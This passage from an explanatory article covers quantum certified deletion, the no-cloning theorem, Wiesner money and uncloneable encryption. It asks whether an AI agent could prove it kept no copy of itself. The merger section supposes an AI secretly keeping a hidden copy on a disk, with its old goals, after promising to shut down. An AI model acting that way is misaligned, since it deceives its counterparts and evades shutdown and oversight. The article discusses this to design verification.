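# Quantum certified deletion, uncloneable encryption and copy-protection as proof that an AI agent kept no copies

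## Why deleting a digital agent cannot be proved classically, and what quantum physics forbids

Certified deletion, uncloneable encryption and copy-protection are techniques of quantum cryptography, which stores or sends information in quantum states. Because nobody can in general copy such a state, these techniques can guarantee that a recipient has destroyed a message, that two people cannot both read it, or that only one working copy of a program exists. Ordinary files cannot provide these guarantees. The usual examples are wills, films and commercial software, but the techniques are also relevant to AI agents. An AI agent today consists of files, and anyone who holds a file can copy it without leaving a trace. It is much less clear whether an agent in some quantum form could prove to somebody else that it has kept no copy of itself. An old proposal about mergers illustrates why anyone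 would want such a proof.

### Two agents that want to merge

The proposal comes from *trade or merge?*, a post by Wei Dai (2008) on the SL4 mailing list, a forum for early debate about superhuman AI. Dai compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two corporations. Corporations can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts and makes them miss some deals because each knows things the other does not, or they can merge, which leaves them with the continuing problem of managers and staff who pursue their own ends. Dai thought that AIs could merge without this second problem. They would build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes by how much an agent wants them), and would transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to check only the construction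 of the new one, which Dai considered much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

Tim Freeman, on the same list, suggested a way to do that harder task. An AI can show what its code is by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other AI watches. To combine the two ideas, A and B agree on a design, build the successor while watching each other, transfer everything they own to it, and shut down.

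Shutting down is the step that causes trouble, and Dai's message does not discuss it. B no longer has a factory after handing it over, but it may still have its own code and memories after handing those over. A partial remedy exists for assets that one side holds back. A and B can program the successor so that if B fails to transfer its assets, the successor acts just as A would have, and vice versa, so neither gains by cheating. But the successor has to notice the failure, and it cannot notice a hidden copy of B on a disk somewhere. That copy has B's old goals, knows how the successor works, and has already secured B's share of the successor's utility function, which A granted in return for B shutting down.

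This matters more if one expects a lot from mergers, as Dai did. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge easily would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the ability to merge is probably part of what makes an AI competitive. A merger is not easy in this sense if each party is left worrying that the other kept a copy of itself. A trusted third party is not always available either. According to the 2008 message, minds that cannot merge and must instead rewrite their own goals could use one, but none is left once only two powers remain.

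The same property of AI systems also creates a legal problem. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the fact that AIs can copy, split, merge and vanish at will, so a court has to determine which AI did the harm before it can hold anyone accountable.

### The copy made beforehand

A prover starts with a file and later claims to have deleted it, and a verifier checks the claim using a test the two have agreed on. The test can be as elaborate as they like, with many rounds of messages, random challenges and encryption. It must at least pass an honest prover, one who follows the instructions and ends up without the file.

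A dishonest prover can first copy the file to a disk that the verifier does not know about, then do exactly what an honest prover would do with the original. The verifier receives the same messages in both cases, or, if the test involves chance, each possible message with the same probability. The verifier therefore accepts the dishonest prover exactly as often as the honest one. More computing power or a cleverer test would not help the verifier. The argument assumes only that copying leaves the original unchanged, which is true of classical files.

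*Quantum Unclonability*, a conference talk (Broadbent, 2021), compares classical files with a physical safe. Alice locks a message in a safe and sends it to Bob, who does not yet have the combination. Bob can return the safe unopened, which proves that he has not read the message, or he can keep it and read the message once he has the combination, but he cannot do both. He can do both with an encrypted file, because he can use one copy for the proof and keep another to read when he gets the key.

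Every way around the argument relies on something besides messages. If the verifier knows exactly how much memory the prover has, the verifier can send that many random bits and later ask for them back. A prover who returns them must have overwritten everything else, unless it has an undeclared disk. Guards, cameras and tamper-proof hardware cover only the places where they have been put, and only the time since. An agent that has run for a year on rented servers may have left copies it does not know of, so even a sincere statement that it kept none could be false.

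### Qubits and measurement

Quantum information does not satisfy the premise. Its unit is the qubit, a physical system with two levels, such as the horizontal and vertical polarisations of a photon. Physicists write the two levels as |0⟩ and |1⟩. A bit must be 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b (the amplitudes) satisfy |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Someone who receives a single qubit cannot read off its amplitudes a and b. *The no-cloning theorem* (Wootters and Zurek, 2025) describes a quantum measurement as a multiple-choice test in which only the listed answers can come out. A pair of states that can serve as the listed answers is called a basis. In the computational basis, the answers are |0⟩ and |1⟩, and a measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, and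 the original amplitudes are lost.

One can equally well measure in the diagonal basis, which consists of |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. For photons these are the two slanting polarisations. Together the two bases give four ways to store one bit in one qubit:

| Basis | Bit | State | Measured in the computational basis | Measured in the diagonal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computational | 0 | 0 | always 0 | 0 or 1, evenly |
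| computational | 1 | 1 | always 1 | 0 or 1, evenly |
| diagonal | 0 | + | 0 or 1, evenly | always 0 |
| diagonal | 1 | − | 0 or 1, evenly | always 1 |

These are the BB84 states, named after the key distribution scheme that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard devised in 1984. Most constructions in this field start from them.

Suppose Alice wants to store the bit 1 and picks the diagonal basis. She prepares |−⟩ and gives it to Bob without naming the basis. If Bob measures in the diagonal basis, he gets 1 with certainty and the qubit is unchanged. If he measures in the computational basis, he gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, because both amplitudes of |−⟩ have size 1/√2 and the minus sign doesn't affect the probabilities. If he gets 0, the qubit is now |0⟩. When Alice later tells him that she used the diagonal basis, he can measure again, but |0⟩ gives 0 or 1 with equal probability in that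 basis, so he can no longer recover the bit. He also could not have found out the basis beforehand, because nothing in a single qubit identifies the basis in which it was prepared.

Reading an unknown quantum state can therefore disturb it, and Bennett and Brassard's scheme uses this disturbance to detect eavesdropping. Alice sends Bob many photons in random BB84 states, and the two later compare a sample of their results. If an eavesdropper measures each photon in a guessed basis and sends Bob a new one in the state she found, she picks the wrong basis half the time. Each wrong guess gives Bob a random bit, so a quarter of his results are wrong where he measured in Alice's basis.

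### The no-cloning theorem and its limits

Bob could do better if he could copy the qubit first and try both bases. No machine can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and the proof takes only a few lines. James Park published one in 1970, and two more followed in 1982, one by Dennis Dieks and one by Wootters and Zurek.

Suppose a machine copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a process acts on a combination of states by acting on each part separately. Fed with |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine must therefore produce

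(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Two copies of |+⟩ would be

|+⟩|+⟩ = ½(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩).

An experimenter could distinguish the two states by measuring the qubits in the computational basis. The machine's two qubits always give the same result, whereas two real copies of |+⟩ would do so only half the time. So a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ cannot copy |+⟩.

A second proof shows that a machine can perfectly copy two different states only if they are orthogonal, meaning that a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. The overlap of two states is their inner product, a number s whose size runs from 0 for orthogonal states to 1 for identical ones. Quantum processes preserve overlaps. Two copies of one state and two copies of the other have overlap s², so a perfect copier needs s = s², which holds only if s is 0 or 1. For |0⟩ and |+⟩, s is 1/√2 and s² is ½, so no machine can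 copy both. Letting the machine leave behind waste that depends on the input does not help. The waste multiplies s² by a factor of size at most 1, and for any s strictly between 0 and 1, s² is already too small.

Anyone who denies the no-cloning theorem on the grounds that linearity is only an approximation must also accept signalling faster than light, which Wootters and Zurek describe as a consequence of cloning. The state that came out of the machine above, (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2, is entangled, so neither qubit has a definite state of its own. If Alice and Bob hold one qubit each and measure in the same basis, computational or diagonal, their results agree at any distance. Suppose Alice encodes a message in her choice of basis. Her measurement leaves Bob's qubit in one of the states of that basis, but he cannot learn from one qubit which basis she chose. With a thousand clones of it, he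 could measure half in each basis and see which half gave the same answer every time, and so receive Alice's message faster than light could carry it.

The theorem forbids less than its name suggests, and for an agent the gaps matter a good deal.

Orthogonal states can be copied. Wootters and Zurek note that one can design a copier for horizontal and vertical polarisation, or one for the two diagonal polarisations, but no single copier can work for both pairs. A classical file written into qubits is a string of |0⟩s and |1⟩s, all from one basis, so it is as easy to copy as a file on a disk. Moving an agent's files onto a quantum computer would therefore not by itself prevent copying. The protection comes from the holder not knowing which basis was used for each qubit.

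The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown states. Someone with a written record that qubit 1 is |1⟩ and qubit 2 is |−⟩ can prepare the same state as often as they like. An agent therefore could not prove deletion by encoding itself, because it would know how to prepare the state again. Somebody else has to prepare the state, or the preparation has to keep the holder from ever learning the description. The theorem also does not cover a classical copy that existed before the encoding.

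The theorem rules out only perfect copies. In 1996, Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described the best universal cloner for a single qubit, where "universal" means that it works equally well on every input. Each of its two copies has fidelity 5/6, where fidelity is the probability that a copy passes a test for being the original state. With probability 2/3 the machine produces two perfect copies, and with probability 1/3 it produces a pair in which exactly one copy, equally likely to be either, passes the test. Each copy therefore passes with probability 2/3 + ½ · 1/3 = 5/6, and both pass together with probability 2/3.

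If each qubit is copied correctly with probability five-sixths, a string of 100 qubits copied one at a time comes out flawless about once in 80 million attempts. But if the string holds a message with enough redundancy, a reader may recover all of it from a copy with one error in six. A forger may also want only the classical message and not care about the quantum state. Broadbent draws this distinction for uncloneable encryption, where success is measured by how well two adversaries can predict the message, not by how well they can clone the ciphertext. No-cloning makes security proofs possible, but a scheme meant to protect a message or a program still needs a proof of its own.

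### Wiesner's money

Stephen Wiesner described the oldest and simplest use of the idea in a paper he wrote around 1968 but could not get published until 1983. A bank makes a note out of n qubits, each in a randomly chosen BB84 state, adds a serial number, and keeps a secret record of the states. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (Sattath, 2022) gives the example of a note with serial number 9 and the five qubits |1⟩, |−⟩, |+⟩, |−⟩, |0⟩. To check it, the bank looks up number 9 and measures the first qubit in the computational basis, where the result must be 1, the second in the diagonal basis, where it must be −, and so on. It rejects the note if any result is wrong. A genuine note always passes undamaged, because the bank measures each qubit in the basis it was prepared in.

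A forger trying to turn one note into two does not know the basis in which each qubit was prepared. The obvious attack is to guess a basis for each qubit, measure in it, and prepare two qubits in the state found. If the guess is right, both pass. If it is wrong, each passes with probability ½, so both pass with probability ¼. The average is 5/8 per qubit. A forger can do better, but for decades nobody had rigorously worked out how much better. *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money* (Molina, Vidick and Watrous, 2012) proved that the best probability of turning one n-qubit note into two that both pass is exactly (3/4)ⁿ. For Sattath's five-qubit note that is 24 per cent, too high for a bank to accept. For 100 qubits it is about three in ten trillion.

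Every physically possible way of turning one note into two corresponds to a matrix that obeys certain linear conditions, and the forger's chance of success is a linear function of that matrix. Maximising this function is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with a companion problem whose solutions give upper bounds on the first. Here the best values of the two problems are equal, so the result is exact and no better attack exists. The forger's 3/4 chance per qubit is higher than the universal cloner's 2/3 because the forger knows that each qubit is in one of only four states and can tailor the machine to them. A bank can reduce the forger's chance to (2/3)ⁿ by choosing a different set of four states, but it can go no lower with single qubits, since the forger can always use the universal cloner.

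Molina and colleagues also analysed a version in which the holder never sends the note back. The bank names a random basis for each qubit, the holder measures in those bases and reports the results, and the bank checks the positions where the named basis matches the one it used to prepare the qubit. The best forger now passes two such tests with probability (3/4 + √2/8)ⁿ, roughly 0.93ⁿ, so the note needs more qubits for the same security. With 100 qubits, a forger still succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts. The advantage is that the holder's answer is an ordinary string of bits, and producing it uses up the note. Deletion certificates, the classical strings a holder gives to show that a quantum ciphertext is no longer readable, work on a similar principle.

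All these figures assume a forger with one note and no chance to practise. *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* (Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues, 2014) considers a bank that returns valid notes to the customer and destroys invalid ones. The forger couples a probe very weakly to one qubit of the note, submits the note, gets it back and repeats. Each round carries only a tiny risk of rejection, and over many rounds the probe reveals the qubit's state. Once the forger knows all the states, the no-cloning theorem no longer prevents copying. The scheme is safe only if the bank replaces each valid note with a fresh one after checking it. That rule is workable for banknotes but more awkward for a program, which its owner wants to run thousands of times, and each run is a chance to learn something about it.

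### Information-theoretic and computational security

The bound of (3/4)ⁿ holds for every forger that quantum mechanics permits, because the optimisation covered all physical processes, with no limit on computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. An attack can still succeed, since (3/4)ⁿ is never zero, but the chance is negligible whatever the attacker can compute. In cryptography, "negligible" usually means shrinking faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows.

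Computational security, the weaker and far more common kind, holds only if some mathematical problem is hard. Sattath illustrates it with factoring. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but people widely believe that no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in a reasonable time, so whoever chose the primes has an advantage over everyone else. A large quantum computer could recover them, so schemes meant to withstand quantum attackers use other problems, above all learning with errors (LWE), which involves solving noisy linear equations. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. An attacker can also store what they cannot yet break and wait for a better algorithm, which is a concern when the attacker may be an AI with a long future and growing abilities.

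Information-theoretic security is often impossible, and quantum money is again an example. Only the bank can check Wiesner's notes, whereas public quantum money would let any shopkeeper check a note with a published procedure. But a forger with unlimited computing power could use that procedure to calculate a state that passes it, then prepare the state repeatedly because its description is known. Molina and colleagues accordingly remark that money which needs no contact with the bank is possible only under computational assumptions. When Sattath surveyed the field in 2022, no scheme for public quantum money had a security proof based on standard computational assumptions.

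## Certified deletion of an encrypted message

Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) describes an encryption scheme based on the kind of measurement that uses up one of Wiesner's notes. Alice gives Bob a ciphertext made partly of qubits and keeps the key. Bob can wait for the key and read the message, or he can measure the qubits in a way that ruins the message and send Alice the results as a deletion certificate. Once Bob has produced a valid certificate, he cannot recover the message even if he later gets the key.

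In 2014, Dominique Unruh had already designed a scheme in which Bob proves the same thing by sending the qubits back, so Alice must be able to receive and test quantum states. In 2018, Honghao Fu and Carl Miller showed that Alice could verify the deletion of a single bit using only classical messages. The Broadbent–Islam scheme handles messages of any length and needs only devices that prepare and measure one qubit at a time, although Bob must also keep the qubits intact until he decides what to do with them.

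### The scheme step by step

The ciphertext contains m qubits, each in a BB84 state. Alice picks k of them at random as check qubits and prepares these in the diagonal basis. She prepares the other s = m − k, which will hide the message, in the computational basis. She chooses every bit at random, so the qubits alone carry no message.

To encrypt a message of n bits, Alice feeds the s computational-basis bits into a hash function, here a randomly chosen rule for condensing a long string into a short one, and gets a mask x of n bits. She sends Bob the qubits together with the classical string

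message ⊕ x ⊕ u,

where u is another random n-bit string and ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The key consists of the positions of the check qubits, the bits in them, the string u and the choice of hash function. With the key, Bob can measure the s message qubits in the computational basis, hash the results to get x, and strip off both masks.

While the key is secret, the mask u hides the message perfectly because it is a one-time pad, a random string as long as the message and never reused. Once the key is revealed, u no longer helps, and the message's secrecy depends on x. Alice leaves x out of the key, so Bob can get it only from the qubits, and he loses it if he measures them in the wrong basis.

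Bob deletes the message by making that wrong measurement. He measures all m qubits in the diagonal basis and sends Alice the m results. She checks only the k check positions, where an honest Bob's results should match the bits she encoded. Real devices make mistakes, so she accepts if fewer than δk of these bits are wrong, where δ is an error rate she fixes in advance. For the same reason, the ciphertext includes some encrypted error-correction data, so that an honest Bob who chooses to decrypt can repair a few wrong bits.

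Here is an example with eight qubits, four in each basis (C for computational, D for diagonal):

| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's basis | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | D |
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State | 1 | + | − | 1 | + | 0 | 1 | − |
| Bob measures all in D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob measures all in C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

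In this example, the message is the single bit 1, u is 0, and the hash is the XOR of the message qubits' bits. Qubits 1, 4, 6 and 7 hold 1, 1, 0 and 1, so x = 1, and Alice sends the classical bit 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0.

If Bob deletes the message, he measures every qubit in the diagonal basis and reports 00110101. Alice checks positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, finds 0, 1, 0, 1, and accepts. Bob's results at the other four positions are random, so even when he later learns the key, x is as likely to him to be 0 as 1.

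Suppose he cheats by measuring every qubit in the computational basis. He then has the four message bits and can read the message once he gets the key. But his results at the check positions are random, and in the table two of them are wrong. He can do no better than guess, so he passes with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. With k check qubits the probability is 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. If Alice tolerates one wrong bit out of four, his chance rises to 5/16. With 100 check qubits and up to nine wrong bits tolerated, it is about 2 in 10¹⁸.

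Bob could instead measure every qubit in a basis halfway between Alice's two bases, which gives him the right bit about 85 per cent of the time whichever basis she used. He passes all four checks with probability 53 per cent. He then needs the sum of the message bits, which he guesses correctly only 62.5 per cent of the time. Alice hashes the bits because, if she used just one of them as the mask, Bob would guess it correctly about 85 per cent of the time.

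### What the definition guarantees

Broadbent and Islam define security through a game. The adversary picks a message. The challenger encrypts either that message (case 1) or a string of zeros of the same length (case 0) and sends the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary produces a certificate, and only then receives the whole key and guesses which case it was, 0 or 1. Let p₁ be the probability, in case 1, that the certificate is valid *and* the guess is 1, and let p₀ be the probability of the same event in case 0. The scheme is secure if |p₁ − p₀| is negligible for every adversary, including one with unlimited computing power.

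In the eight-qubit example, the Bob who reads everything achieves a difference of 1/16, or about 0.06. The Bob who measures halfway between the two bases achieves 0.53 × (0.625 − 0.375), or about 0.13, so eight qubits are far too few. With 100 qubits in each basis, the difference for the halfway attack falls to about 10⁻²².

The definition concerns the chance that Alice accepts *and* Bob knows something about the message. Broadbent and Islam point out that it would be a mistake to ask instead how much Bob knows *given that* Alice accepted. A Bob who always reads the message will very rarely pass, but whenever he does, he has everything he needs, however many check qubits there are. So when Alice accepts a certificate, she knows that a cheat had almost no chance of passing. But if she was already sure that Bob would cheat, his passing doesn't make it certain, or even likely, that he deleted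 the message.

A deletion certificate is evidence of deletion only if Bob could not have decrypted the message before issuing it. If he already has the key, he knows that qubits 1, 4, 6 and 7 hold the message and that Alice will ignore whatever he reports for them. He measures those four in the computational basis and the others in the diagonal basis, makes up four bits for the message positions, and passes Alice's check with certainty. No scheme of this kind can prevent this, because anyone with the key and the ciphertext can read the message and write it down.

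To prove the scheme secure, Broadbent and Islam change how Alice prepares the qubits. She creates m entangled pairs, sends Bob one half of each, and measures her own halves in her chosen bases. This leaves Bob's halves in random BB84 states, as before. Bob cannot tell when she measures, so the proof can delay her measurements until she has his certificate. The check positions are still a random sample to Bob at that point. If his string matches her diagonal results on nearly all of the sample, it would almost certainly have matched on nearly all the remaining qubits if she had measured those in the diagonal basis too.

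She measures them in the computational basis instead, and here an uncertainty relation applies. Bob's uncertainty about the computational results, plus the uncertainty about the diagonal results that his certificate leaves open, must come to at least s bits. The sampling argument limits the diagonal part to s·h(δ + ν) bits, where ν is a margin for sampling error and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Bob therefore lacks at least s(1 − h(δ + ν)) bits of information about the computational results. Hashing them down to a sufficiently short string gives a mask that is almost perfectly random to him. The final bound on |p₁ − p₀| is

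√(2^(n − s(1 − h(δ + ν)))) + 4 exp(−s k² ν² / (m(k + 1))).

For a 1,000-bit message and 10,000 qubits, half of them check qubits, with δ = 2 per cent and ν = 10 per cent, the first term is negligible and the second is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. This example also leaves room for the error-correction data, which Bob can read once he has the key. Short messages therefore need roughly ten qubits per bit, and longer ones need fewer per bit.

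### Public keys

The scheme's main inconvenience is that each message needs its own key, which is longer than the message, so someone who stores files in the cloud to save space gains little. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) removed this restriction. In its scheme, Alice encrypts the message as Broadbent and Islam do, then encrypts the one-time key under Carol's public key and attaches it. The cloud holds the ciphertext and can delete it, while Carol keeps a single private key for all her files. If that private key leaks after the cloud has deleted a file, the file is still safe.

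The construction is obvious, but proving it secure took some work. The proof has to show that anyone who defeats the combined scheme could also break the public-key encryption inside it. The codebreaker runs the adversary as a subroutine and must give it the private key after it produces a certificate, but the codebreaker does not have that key. Hiroka and colleagues therefore use a special type of public-key encryption that lets them create a fake ciphertext first and later a fake private key that decrypts it to any chosen text. Cryptographers can build this type of encryption from any ordinary public-key scheme.

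They did the same for attribute-based encryption, in which each private key opens only ciphertexts whose labels satisfy the key's policy, so one stored file can serve many readers with different permissions. For this they had to assume that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour was scrambled.

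### Everlasting security

No public-key scheme can be information-theoretically secure, because the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message, and a computer with unlimited power could work it out. Hiroka and colleagues therefore proved security only against adversaries whose computing power stays limited even after deletion. Their proof does not rule out that Bob could delete the qubits, produce a valid certificate, keep the classical part of the ciphertext, and recover the message from it if somebody breaks the encryption thirty years later.

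Bartusek and Khurana (2022), in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, proved that it need not. Their schemes have everlasting security, which means that the adversary must have limited computing power up to the moment of producing a valid certificate but may have unlimited power from then on. To encrypt one bit b, Alice prepares qubits with random bits in random bases, as before. She adds up the bits in the computational basis without carrying, and calls the result the parity. The ciphertext consists of the qubits and

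Enc(list of bases, b ⊕ parity),

where Enc can be any encryption that hides its contents from efficient quantum adversaries. With public-key encryption as Enc, the result is public-key encryption with certified deletion. The same recipe works for attribute-based encryption, now without obfuscation, and for fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on data that it cannot read.

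The proof must show that Bob's remaining state after deletion contains almost no information about b, even though the ciphertext determined b completely before deletion and he has kept every classical bit. Bartusek and Khurana first replace b ⊕ parity with a coin flip, and at the end of the experiment they discard every run in which the coin disagrees with the value it replaced. This means b isn't used until after the certificate, and because half of the runs remain, any advantage Bob had shrinks by at most a factor of two. They also switch to entangled pairs, so that Alice's measurements, which determine the parity, can be delayed until after the certificate too.

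The remaining step is to show that the parity is random from Bob's point of view. If he knew nothing about the bases, the sampling argument would apply, and a valid certificate would mean that Alice's unmeasured message qubits were in a combination of diagonal-basis strings, each differing from Bob's certificate in only a few places. But Bob holds an encryption of the bases, which might have helped him.

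Somebody holding Alice's qubits could test for this condition efficiently by measuring them in the diagonal basis and counting the disagreements. If the encrypted bases helped Bob to pass Alice's check while violating the condition, then running Bob followed by the test would distinguish an encryption of the bases from an encryption of zeros. No efficient procedure can do this if Enc is secure, so the condition holds except with negligible probability.

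Once it holds, the parity is random regardless of computing power. The operation whose two outcomes are the two parities flips every bit in the diagonal basis. It turns any string that differs from the certificate in fewer than half its places into one that differs in more than half, and Alice's state contains no strings of the second kind. The two parities are therefore exactly equally likely, whatever else Bob has stored. The proof needs the hardness assumption only to establish a fact about the qubits at one moment, and a later breakthrough in codebreaking cannot undo that fact.

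Bartusek and Khurana argue that Bob cannot get round this with homomorphic encryption, because computing on the quantum ciphertext to encrypt b classically produces a superposition of many different classical encryptions of b. Bob would need to copy one of them, run the computation backwards to restore the original ciphertext, delete it honestly, and break his classical copy years later. But copying one measures the superposition, and he can then no longer run the computation backwards to get a state that passes the check.

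Everlasting security does not protect a message whose encryption fails *before* deletion. An adversary who breaks Enc while still holding the qubits learns the bases, reads the message, and produces a perfect certificate. Alice therefore has to trust the assumption behind Enc for as long as the ciphertext is stored, which might be decades for an archive.

The other drawback was the number of qubits needed. The proof guesses the masked bit, and guessing n bits at once would lose a factor of 2ⁿ instead of two, so schemes encrypted messages one bit at a time, with a fresh batch of qubits for each. The size of a batch grows with the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. At 128 qubits per bit, a message of a million bits takes 128 million qubits. In October 2026, *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed this overhead without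 idealised assumptions. Its scheme uses larger symbols in place of bits, and its proof guesses one symbol of the message at a time. The symbols not being guessed leak information about the bases, so the scheme hides this information behind a further random pad, which Alice puts inside the encryption. For messages much longer than the security parameter, the number of qubits can come as close as one likes to the number of message bits.

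### Classical uploads and public checks

In all these schemes Alice needs a quantum device and a quantum channel to Bob. If she instead sent him instructions for preparing the ciphertext, he could follow them twice, delete one copy and keep the other. A sender with only classical equipment therefore has to interact with Bob while his machine produces the state. Besides their public-key and attribute-based schemes, Hiroka and colleagues gave two that work this way. One assumes that LWE is hard and treats a hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. The other needs more exotic tools, one-shot signatures and extractable witness encryption, but it lets anyone check the certificate.

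In the Broadbent–Islam scheme, only Alice can check a deletion certificate, because the check uses the secret positions and bits. Bob could forge a certificate if she published them before deletion, and if she publishes them afterwards, an outsider has to trust that she reports them truthfully. This matters whenever the person who wants proof of deletion did not encrypt the data.

Bartusek (2023), in *Tutorial Talk*, describes most of these schemes as variations on one design, in which the message is encoded in one basis, the certificate in another, and the information needed to read the message is encrypted. To allow public checks, Alice can prepare a state that is an equal superposition of two secret strings in a suitable basis, and encode the message bit as the plus or minus sign between them. Bob deletes the bit by measuring in that basis, which destroys the sign and gives him one of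 the two strings at random as his certificate. Alice applies a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse to each string and publishes the results. Anyone can then apply the function to Bob's string and compare, but cannot feasibly recover a valid certificate from the published values.

*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, September 2026) combines this idea with a purely classical upload, assuming only that LWE is hard. Alice sends Bob a function under which inputs come in pairs that share an output. Finding such a pair is hard without a secret trapdoor, which Alice keeps. Bob's machine evaluates the function on a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves a superposition of the two inputs that produce it. The output is random, so Bob cannot recreate the state by repeating the process. Alice uses her trapdoor to find both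 inputs, and further messages put the sign in place. To delete the data, Bob measures his state and sends the input he finds, and anybody can check that it gives the recorded output. Alice can also recover her data through a classical exchange that leaves Bob unable to read it even with the key.

A classical upload probably rules out everlasting security. Kalai and Raizes explain that Alice and Bob's messages determine the quantum state, and Bob can keep those messages forever. With enough computing power, he could calculate the state from them and read the bit. Their guarantee after deletion therefore holds if the key leaks, but not if the underlying cryptographic assumption is broken.

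### Putting only the key in quantum form

Ordinary encryption software usually encrypts a file with a fast cipher such as AES, the standard for bulk data, and uses a slower method only for the short AES key. Alice could do the same. She encrypts the file under a 256-bit key, leaves the result on Bob's ordinary disks, and gives him the key inside a certified-deletion ciphertext. The 10,000 qubits of the earlier example are more than enough for the key, whether the file is a letter or the weights of a large AI model. When Bob produces a valid certificate, he has lost the key, and without it the file is unreadable.

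After deletion, the encrypted file stays unreadable only as long as AES holds. The file is classical, so Bob can keep as many copies as he likes, and the certificate covers none of them. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, and an adversary with unlimited computing power could try each one until the file made sense. A flaw in AES discovered in 2050 would also expose the file. Security after deletion is therefore computational rather than everlasting. Replacing AES with a one-time pad would restore everlasting security, but the pad would have to be as long as the file and would need as much quantum protection as the file itself.

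The hybrid scheme has a second weakness, which applies even if Bob's computing power is limited. In the full scheme, the entire key can leak after deletion without harm. In the hybrid, the qubits protect only the 256-bit AES key, so if Alice keeps a copy of it and the copy leaks, Bob can open the file at once, even if he has given her a valid deletion certificate.

Dey and Safavi-Naini (2026), in *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model*, reverse this arrangement, so that the part of the ciphertext that conveys the key is classical and the part that carries the data is quantum. Alice and Bob start with related random strings, about which an eavesdropper may know something, and use them to agree on a key without any hardness assumption. One of the two constructions then encrypts the data with the Broadbent–Islam scheme. This construction is information-theoretically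 secure both before and after deletion, but it needs a key at least as long as the message.

The other construction uses a short key of fixed length. For each bit of the message, Alice prepares a batch of random BB84 states and uses AES to encrypt the list of bases and the masked bit, exactly as in Bartusek and Khurana's construction. Secrecy is computational before deletion and information-theoretic afterwards. Until Bob deletes, the scheme depends on AES withstanding quantum attack, which nobody has proved. Dey and Safavi-Naini describe the scheme as avoiding hardness assumptions, which is true only of assumptions about problems such as LWE.

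Both this construction and the key-only hybrid use AES. The hybrid uses it to protect the file, so breaking AES reveals the file. Dey and Safavi-Naini's construction uses it to protect the list of bases and a masked bit, which are useless once Bob has measured the qubits. Everlasting security therefore requires a number of qubits that grows with the data. An owner who puts only the key in quantum form avoids nearly all of these qubits but has to rely on AES for as long as the file is worth reading.

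### The sender's own copy

In all of these schemes, the prover is Bob, who receives a ciphertext from Alice. The certificate shows that Bob can no longer recover the message from what Alice sent him, though he may still know the message. In the security game, the adversary chooses the message and knows it throughout, but after deletion cannot tell whether the ciphertext contained that message or a string of zeros.

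Deleting data is also different from giving up a program. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) distinguishes revoking access to secret data, which certified deletion does, from revoking the ability to evaluate a function. Someone who has been running a program has already been able to use it, unlike Bob, who has never seen the key.

For an agent, the most important limit is that these schemes, like the no-cloning theorem, do not cover copies made before the encryption, when Alice had the message in readable form. If an agent encrypts its own code and memories and hands over the ciphertext, it can later obtain proof that the recipient destroyed what it received. But the recipient gets no proof that the agent deleted the original, and the agent may still have it.

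## Uncloneable encryption and the proof of 2026 that one bit can be protected

A deletion certificate shows Alice that Bob has deleted an encrypted message. She may instead worry that Bob will share the ciphertext with a friend and that both will read the message once the key gets out. Uncloneable encryption is meant to prevent this by ensuring that at most one person can decrypt the ciphertext, even if Alice publishes the key.

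### The game

The definition is a game in which Alice is the only honest player.

1. Alice picks a random key and a random bit, encrypts the bit, and sends the ciphertext to a pirate who does not know the key.
2. The pirate turns the ciphertext into two quantum systems, by any process that physics allows, and gives one to Bob and one to Charlie. From then on Bob and Charlie cannot communicate.
3. Alice tells both of them the key.
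4. Each names a bit. They win if both name Alice's bit.

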